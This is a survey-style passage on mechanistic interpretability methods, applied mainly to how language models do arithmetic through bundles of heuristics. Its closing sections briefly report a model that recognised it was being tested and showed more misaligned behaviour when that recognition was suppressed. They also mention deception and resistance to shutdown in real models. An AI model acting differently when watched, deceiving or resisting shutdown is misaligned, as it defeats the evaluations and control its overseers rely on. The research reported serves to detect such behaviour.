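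Labels also leave out the size of each neuron's contribution. The answer depends on the sum of these contributions, so knowing that one neuron raises the logits of even numbers and another raises those of numbers near 160 isn't enough to predict which number gets the highest logit.

### Groups with the same period

Feucht and colleagues sorted their 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B into six groups by period. This summary has an advantage over the families because it can accurately describe a group, such as the period-5 neurons, even if it doesn't accurately describe any single neuron in the group. The groups also write in perpendicular directions, so a researcher can describe each one separately.

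The grouping correctly predicts that removing the two neurons with period 2 makes the model confuse neighbouring answers. The accuracy lost when only the 28 neurons are active in layer 18 measures what the summary leaves out.

Its main weakness is narrow coverage. It describes one layer of a 32-layer model, and the choice of neurons depends on a cutoff. The same cutoff gave 28 neurons for addition but only 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, all of them among the 28.

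### Neurons as slices of an integral

A single formula can sometimes replace a group of neurons. Yip and colleagues found one for the MLP in a network that adds modulo 59 with the Pizza algorithm, where the layer has to double the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues had run every pair of numbers and confirmed that the layer does this, but that test doesn't show how.

Each neuron has a phase φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a−b, its activation is ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], and its weight on candidate c is cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, as in He and colleagues' network, and this pattern fits the main frequency of nearly every neuron. With infinitely many neurons whose phases were spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons would become an integral with an exact value:

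∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the Clock's score. The formula works because ReLU sets the negative parts of the cosine wave to zero, and the resulting wave contains a component at twice the angle. The output weights also use twice the phase, so integrating over all phases keeps that component and cancels the others.

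The real network has 512 neurons shared among four frequencies. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under the curve, as in numerical integration. The neuron's phase fixes the rectangle's position, its activation times its output weight gives the height, and a scaling factor in its weights gives the width. If h is the curve, the error is at most

(steepest slope of h) · Σᵢ ∫ |x − φᵢ| dx

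where the i-th integral runs over the width of rectangle i. The slope never exceeds 2 whatever a, b and c are, so one calculation covers every input. For N evenly spaced neurons with equal weights, the bound is 2π²/N. Doubling the number of neurons would double the length of a list, but it leaves the formula unchanged and halves the bound on its error.

In the trained network, the measured error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. The bound guaranteed only that it was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This is still better than assuming that the integral is zero, which would give an error of 100%. The bound is loose because it adds up the errors as if they never cancelled, whereas an overlap between rectangles partly makes up for a gap next to it. The phases are also less evenly spaced than in the ideal case. At one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged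 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what random placement would produce.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10% for 295 of those. The integral therefore describes most, but not all, of these networks well.

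The integral also describes only part of the layer. ReLU(x) equals |x|/2 + x/2, and the integral's value comes entirely from the |x|/2 term. The Pizza formula explains 99% of the variance in that term's contribution to the logits, and the Clock formula explains 85%. For the full logits, the Pizza formula explains 86% and the Clock formula 98%. The difference comes from the weaker waves at double the main frequencies, which the simple integral omits.

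This kind of summary needs neurons that vary smoothly along one quantity, such as phase. Llama's range neurons might qualify if ordered by the midpoints of their ranges. The period groups are less suitable because they average fewer than five neurons each, which are easier to list than to integrate over. Yip and colleagues say their approach is highly labour-intensive and needs automated tools to be practical.

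### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph summarises how a model produced one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to find the rough path and the exact path for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has four steps:

1. Train a replacement for the MLP layers, made of features that are rarely active.
2. Run the prompt, hold the attention weights at their original values and add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The replacement model then gives the same output as the original, and the features affect one another linearly.
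3. Prune the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
4. Merge features with similar roles into groups, called supernodes.

Ameisen and colleagues use the error nodes, which hold whatever the features can't explain, to calculate two scores. The completeness score (unrelated to the completeness of a circuit) is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence that a reader can trace from the output back to the prompt without passing through an error node. If each step in a three-step chain gets 10% of its input from an error node, the completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

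Arora and colleagues avoid error nodes by building the graph from the model's own neurons. They multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the logits of the leading answers with respect to that activation, and keep neurons that supply at least 0.5% of the total. The gradient comes from a linear approximation that holds only for the given prompt. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", this left 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

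Summarising an attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Automatic grouping is much faster but has worked badly for addition. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that depend on the same input tokens and promote the same answers. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, so a pair that scores 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for answers gets only 0.18. It then uses language models to describe each group.

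Applying this method to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 produced 256 groups, with names such as "sums near 42". More than 50 of them appear in the graph for 18 + 24. The researchers set each group to zero in one test and doubled it in another, and 42 remained the top answer every time. Its probability was between 91% and 94% in most of these tests and never fell below 70%.

A bundle of heuristics has difficulty passing this test because many groups support the same answer, so the others can make up for the loss of one. But the direction of the small changes is still informative, and some groups have names that suggest the opposite direction, which is worse than having no name. Removing "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 94%, while doubling the group lowered it to 89%. The name "first operand echo" suggests that the group makes the model repeat 18, but doubling it almost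 eliminated 18 as an answer, and removing it raised the probability of 18 to 24%, from about 7% in most other tests.

Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, in which a language model describes each feature from text that activates it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. In Gemma-2-2B, this method found the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. But only 12 of the 1,885 groups it produced for about 200 addition problems had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most groups were named after a digit or symbol in the problem.

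The addition groups nevertheless scored well on the usual automatic measure of quality. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This score measures whether a group's members resemble each other, which isn't one of the four things a summary needs.

A graph covers only one prompt, so a graph for 36 + 59 doesn't predict the answer to 18 + 24. Unpruned graphs are also large. Even for verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

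### Decomposing the weights

Grouping works poorly if the parts are badly chosen to begin with. Parameter decomposition looks for better parts by splitting the weights themselves, instead of finding patterns in the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each term reads one direction from its input, V_c, and writes one direction to its output, U_c. A matrix can have more terms than it has rows or columns. Training looks for terms that meet four requirements:

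- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are needed for any one input.
- The rest can be missing in any combination without changing the model's output on that input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The requirement about combinations is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which removes everything outside a circuit at once. If two of the removed terms cancel out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Earlier versions of the method tested random combinations, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

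The method has grown quickly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) points out that every component in the original version was as large as the whole network, so the method used a lot of memory. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains how the stochastic version reduced memory use with simple terms like those above and by learning to predict which ones are needed for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues have now decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Some of the parts span several attention heads, including a pair that together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

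This is promising for bundles of heuristics because the method aims to reproduce the model's whole output, not just its top answer. A heuristic that only strengthens an already correct answer should therefore still count as needed. But the method produces a better list of parts, which somebody still has to summarise. The model is also about 120 times smaller than Llama3-8B, and the detailed case studies concern pronouns and closing brackets, not arithmetic. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by recovering only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen data. Arithmetic problems would be a natural choice for that data.

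### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm and, unlike the methods so far, doesn't need a list of parts to combine. For calendar questions, the algorithm might be "compute S = a + b, then convert S to a month". The researcher then tests whether something inside the model plays the role of S.

The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that copies only the proposed S from one run into another. The algorithm predicts the new answer, and the score is the fraction of swaps after which the model gives it. S is unlikely to occupy a single neuron, so researchers often search for a small set of directions that carry it. If h₁ is the activation that they want to change and h₂ is the one that supplies the new value, the swap is

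h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where the columns of R are the chosen directions. Training adjusts R until the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues used at most 8 directions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and addition.

The resulting summary is one line long, no matter how many neurons compute S. It also predicts the effects of interventions. Researchers test it this way, and the score measures how often the predictions fail.

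But the test may be too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if the maps they use between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose an activation at the "=" sign still contains both operands. A flexible enough map could compute the carry from them, and researchers could mistake the result for a "carry" variable in the model. The swaps might then succeed even though the model had never computed a carry.

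The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as R, which can select and combine directions but can't do column addition. Sutter and colleagues accept that this restriction makes the test informative again, but point out that it relies on an assumption about how models store information. Without that assumption, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat this as a question about which operations on a network should count as evidence. They note that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so the linear assumption isn't always true. However, they know of no pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about linear maps from brain activity to computational models,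 which some consider too permissive and others too restrictive.

The best reply to the triviality objection in any particular case is to use the map for something it wasn't trained on. Feucht and colleagues found the directions for addition and for months separately, then copied sums between the two tasks. A map that only fitted its training examples would be unlikely to turn 6 + 8 into February. The objection is therefore fairly weak against their result, but it is still a good reason to distrust a high score without such a test.

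The larger problem is that causal abstraction doesn't explain how the model computes S. The same swaps would succeed whether the neurons used trigonometry, hundreds of range rules or a lookup table.

### The length of a proof

Compact proofs measure how good an explanation of a model is without relying on a reader's judgement. In this method, a program uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), and Wu and colleagues later applied it to group operations. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of the model. A program that uses a correct explanation can skip most of that computation. An explanation is therefore good if its proof is short and the accuracy it guarantees is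 close to the model's real accuracy.

The Pizza network's MLP has 512 neurons and reads and writes vectors of 128 numbers. Checking all 3,481 pairs of inputs takes roughly 3,481 × 512 × 128 steps, or 228 million. Yip and colleagues aimed for a method whose number of steps grows with 512 × 128 + 3,481, or about 69,000. But its guarantee is looser, with a proved bound on the error 11 to 16 times the measured error.

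Gross and colleagues tested compact proofs on one-layer transformers without MLPs that find the largest of several numbers. More understanding allowed shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They acknowledge that the proofs gave no fundamentally new insights into the networks. Wu and colleagues went further and used proofs to choose between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares standards for judging explanations in interpretability, describes compact proofs as valuable because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity.

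The main obstacle, which Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors", is especially serious for a bundle of heuristics. An explanation gets each part slightly wrong, and the errors have no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction. Suppose a summary describes 200 neurons, and its estimate of each neuron's effect on the correct answer's lead is off by up to 0.05. In the worst case, the total error is 10, which is more than enough to change the answer. If the errors were all 0.05 with random signs, the typical total would be only about 0.7. The summary could therefore be right on almost every problem even if nothing could be proved from it. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. These estimates would suit language models better, but they would no longer be proofs.

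### The methods compared on addition

The table compares the methods on addition or the closest task for which there is a result:

| Method | Summary it gives | Evidence of what is missing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of rules | Neurons detect ranges, remainders and digits | About 9% of the top neurons in Llama3-8B have no label | Hides partial fits |
| Shared periods | Six groups add on circles | Accuracy falls from 95% to 86% with only these neurons in layer 18 | Covers one layer |
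| Integral | One formula for all neurons at a frequency | Error of 3% to 5% in the Pizza network | Needs neurons that follow one smooth pattern |
| Attribution graph | A rough path and an exact path give 95 for 36 + 59 | Error nodes and pruned features | Covers one prompt |
| Parameter decomposition | None yet for arithmetic | Not measured for arithmetic | Produces another list of parts |
| Causal abstraction | Compute the sum, then convert it to a month | Share of swaps that fail | Doesn't explain how the model adds |
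| Compact proof | A guaranteed accuracy for a small network | Gap between the proved and real accuracy | Small errors add up |

The integral is the best summary in the table for a large group of neurons. It replaces more than a hundred neurons at each frequency with a one-line formula, and its error has a proven bound. But it describes a small network whose neurons all follow the same pattern, and no comparable formula exists for addition in a language model.

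For language models, the most useful summary combines causal abstraction with the period groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, six groups of neurons in layer 18 do much of the addition, and later layers convert the total into the form the question requires. This short description correctly predicts that copying a sum from "6+8=" into a question about months will produce February. It doesn't predict that the model gets only 55% of month questions right when the sum is above 12, because nobody has described how the conversion works.

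## Do methods developed on small networks work on bundles of heuristics?

Interpretability researchers often develop a method on a small network and then apply it to a language model. Four conditions make the small network easier to study, and a bundle of heuristics may meet none of them:

| Condition in the small network | Methods that depend on it | What changes in a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Few components matter | Ablating components one at a time, tracing a circuit by hand | Other components make up for the missing one |
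| One mechanism handles every input | Averaging effects over prompts, giving each task one circuit and one score | Different rules matter for different prompts |
| The task suggests a basis | Fourier analysis, tests for cosets, progress measures for grokking | Researchers have to guess a basis or learn one from data |
| Researchers can check every input | Exact accuracy, comparing a formula with the network on all inputs | Tests cover only a sample of prompts |

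Ablating components one at a time already works badly in fairly small language models. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes an attempt to rank learned features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B by ablating each one separately. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect when ablated alone, which the paper attributes to redundancy. The method therefore had to order the rest at random.

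 Methods based on gradients did better beyond that point.

A basis that suits the task can also mislead, as the circle of twelve months did in Llama-3.1-8B. Checking every input is still partly possible in arithmetic, since Nikankin and colleagues could run their models on every pair of operands. But the same neurons are also active in ordinary text, so a label that fits every sum may describe only part of what a neuron does.

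### Networks with a planted circuit

To check whether a method finds the right mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Instructions that change the value at each position become MLP layers, and instructions that combine values from several positions become attention heads.

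The program that calculates the proportion of x's so far needs one MLP layer, which writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, and one attention head, which then averages those numbers over all positions up to the current one. For "xacx", the results are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so it's easy to see what each part does.

Unlike ordinary networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and their variables never share directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to contain a known circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. They then copied a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and trained the network to give the answer that the program gives after the same swap.

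InterpBench trains its networks with a "strictness loss", which penalises a network if swapping a component not assigned to any part of the algorithm changes its output. Without this loss, those components could still affect the answer. InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Researchers can use these networks to check whether a method misses a mechanism they know is there. The networks are much less useful for testing how a method handles overlapping mechanisms, because the strictness loss trains them not to have any. In InterpBench, a search that tests connections one at a time clearly beat one that learns which components to keep. But testing connections one at a time works best in a network without duplicate mechanisms, and the same search could do badly where any four of ten heuristics are enough to produce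 the answer.

Knowing the circuit doesn't guarantee a reliable faithfulness score either. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size in ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models. They checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score in each pair also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

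In one InterpBench network, zero ablation gave the worse circuit the higher score in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. On average, the circuits that wrongly scored higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better circuits. Replacing activations with those from other prompts, rather than with zeros, reduced these mistakes to about 1%. But for circuits that automatic searches found in the pretrained models, this method still put 13% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. The test of which circuit is better also uses activations from other prompts, so the comparison somewhat favours that kind of ablation.

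A testbed for bundles would need several planted rules that lead to the same answer, with enough overlap that the network could lose some and still answer correctly. A method's score would be the share of planted rules it found. Researchers could probably write a program with such rules for Tracr. InterpBench gives each network a single intended circuit, but researchers could probably adapt its training to assign each rule to a different component.

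*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) came closer to the messiness of language by training a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can write to the residual stream at any position, which forces neurons to specialise. Given a description of a neuron, another language model was right 87% of the time about whether a new example activated it. For neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, it was right 61% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

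For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability the model gives to "eat". Removing those 11 left 20% of the original probability, so other neurons support the same answer. The researchers know every unit in this model, but they didn't plant the rules it uses, so they can't use it to check whether a method has found all the rules.

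### Circuit tracing on the greater-than task

Researchers can also test a new method on a mechanism already studied in a real language model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for attribution graphs, using the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that work together on this task. When the prompt says a war began in 1741, these neurons raise the scores of end years after 41 and lower those of earlier ones.

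Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features to replace the MLP layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later layers. Goodfire built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the starting year to see how the most influential features behaved.

The method recovered part of the mechanism without any experiments designed for the task. The most influential features tended to be in later layers and raised the scores of large numbers. One of them also responds to late years in ordinary text, even in Roman numerals. But its effect hardly depends on the starting year, and it can raise the score of 62 even when the war began in 1790. The comparison the task requires between the two years was therefore much less clear than in the original neurons.

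Other features made the mechanism look more complicated:

- One affects the answer only when the starting year is between 1706 and 1714.
- Another does so only for 1711, and promotes numbers around 11.
- A third promotes even numbers after an odd year, and is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".
- A fourth promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task usually needs.

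Goodfire notes that some of these features look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons do. If the features are accurate, GPT-2's mechanism is closer to a bag of heuristics than the earlier study suggested, but if they are artefacts, circuit tracing can make a general mechanism look like a bag of heuristics. The replication can't show which is true, because the mechanism from the earlier study is only partly understood and its circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. Goodfire also selected features using a single prompt, and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

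Toy models show that such artefacts can occur. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that input, although the layer processes it like any other. Training penalises active features, so handling a common input with one special feature incurs a smaller penalty than using several general ones. In a preliminary experiment, Olah removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

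*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar problem with serial steps. In a toy network that computes a logical formula in two steps, a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce the right outputs with features that lead straight from the inputs to the answer, so the explanation leaves out the intermediate step.

Both errors replace a general or multi-step procedure with parallel special cases, which resemble a bag of heuristics. A transcoder's features are therefore weak evidence that a model uses such a bag unless researchers also test them in the original model. The evidence for the "6 + 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger, because replacing the feature changed the model's answer as predicted.

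### Looking for a better basis

Some researchers respond to these difficulties by looking for a better basis, hoping that a tangled mechanism will turn out to be simple, as modular multiplication did. Korznikov and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the specialised neurons in their model, and each neuron in the MLP mixed about 150 of the specialised ones. Someone who saw only the mixed neurons could easily conclude that the layer had no clear parts.

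The usual tools for undoing such mixtures only partly recovered the original neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns features that add up to a layer's output, while a transcoder learns features that predict that output from the layer's input. The researchers compared each neuron's true output vector with the closest one each method learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, an advantage they wouldn't have on an ordinary language model.

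Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features, and they suggest that a learned basis may therefore not be necessary. Using the model's own neurons avoids the artefacts of replacing them, but it can still leave hundreds of neurons to explain. A better basis also can't help much where the content itself is irregular, such as which sport each athlete plays.

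### Training models with fewer connections

Researchers at OpenAI trained new models with simpler circuits instead of untangling an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they mean-ablated everything else. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on code.

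One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Because a long list dilutes this average, the researchers predicted that the full model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

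That successful prediction is better evidence than the small size of the circuits, because a search can find small circuits that the model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then ran the search on a nonsense task. The model had to continue sentences like "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was a girl's and "is" if it was a boy's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

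Another experiment used a task that two heuristics can solve. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", a model can choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The search used only prompts with one boy and one girl, where both rules work. Many of the 77 successful searches found only the opposite-gender rule, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender prompts right, so it can't have relied on that rule alone. Drori points out that these results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Drori also used zero ablation, and thinks mean ablation might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

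Other work in 2026 is more encouraging about the models themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can understand the function of a substantial fraction of the remaining weights, a far larger fraction than in dense models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models to choose the next step in short logic proofs. Some components appeared only in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules. Removing these components from a sparse model hurt its performance on those proofs but had little effect on its performance on proofs with a single rule.

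Sheng and Fu also found that the circuits of dense and sparse models shared many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but far fewer when the researchers broke them at random. The method of comparison therefore affects whether two models seem to share a circuit. The researchers knew the rules of the task in advance, but this didn't tell them which components a model uses to apply those rules.

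The main drawback of sparse training is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret frontier models fully this way. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

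Another option, which takes less compute, is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When Gao and colleagues changed the feature for the type of quotation mark in such a sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A second example, involving colons, worked less well. The researchers suggest using bridges to study narrow but important behaviour such as deception. This would work only if the sparse model used the same mechanism as the dense one, which two examples are too few to establish.

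### Narrower goals

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, recommends that more researchers give up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. The team that wrote it includes Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the modular addition network. They propose choosing a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a task where failure would be obvious, and trying simple methods first.

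Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

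The team's own work on sparse autoencoders also influenced the change. They had expected classifiers built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. They say they learned more from such tests than from months of reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error, because nobody knew how small that error had to be for the features to be useful.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding practical benefits within about ten years discourages the curiosity-driven work that leads to major scientific discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The team doesn't oppose ambitious reverse engineering, but thinks researchers should judge it by its results on tasks.

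Narrower goals suit bundles of heuristics because an intervention can be useful even if nobody can list all the mechanisms it affects. They are less suitable for finding out whether a model has any other mechanism that could produce the same behaviour.

### Why is it harder to show that no other mechanism contributes?

A successful intervention can show that a mechanism is present. For example, Feucht and colleagues copied sums between tasks to show that Llama-3.1-8B could use a shared sum. But showing that nothing else contributes requires a claim about every other component, in every combination and on every input.

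Nanda and colleagues came close to this for addition modulo 113, because their network failed once they removed the ten key directions. But Llama-3.1-8B could still do some additions without its 28 addition neurons, so other components must also contribute.

Researchers who find some of the rules in a bundle can miss others that rarely apply. If a rule matters for one prompt in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one where it matters. Researchers can also miss rules that apply often but are redundant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when there is redundancy, a small circuit can account for the whole effect and still omit components that contribute.

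Even tiny networks can have several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that several algorithms could match the same network. In GPT-2, Chen, Jin and colleagues found a three-edge circuit for IOI. When they excluded any one of those edges, they could still find another circuit that worked well.

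Stricter tests can narrow the gap. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, replying to Drori, recommended testing circuits with the same kind of worst-case ablation that Bushnaq and colleagues use. A circuit that passes is much less likely to depend on lucky cancellations, though the test still covers only the chosen prompts.

### How far are the models studied from the frontier?

Most of the detailed findings about language models come from models that were at least two years old by December 2026, including Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, public tools for attribution graphs have supported Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models.

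Current models can also write long passages of reasoning, call tools and continue from the results. To compute 226 − 68, a model might write out the subtraction column by column or run a line of Python. The heuristics that produce an answer in a single pass would then matter less than the ones that determine what the model writes or which tool it uses. A later step could also correct an earlier mistake. An attribution graph describes how a model produces one token, but a long answer contains thousands, and each depends on those before it.

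*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) addresses part of this problem by building an attribution graph for each step of written reasoning. It looks for structural patterns in the graphs that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones, without identifying the circuits. These patterns could help detect errors, but they wouldn't explain how the model selects its overall approach.

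Developers report useful but partial results. Google DeepMind said in late 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, long reasoning and agents that use tools. The team also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough for the frontier. But it credited interpretability with discovering that models plan ahead, and with helping to explain deception and resistance to shutdown in real models. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour could have been higher than 8%.
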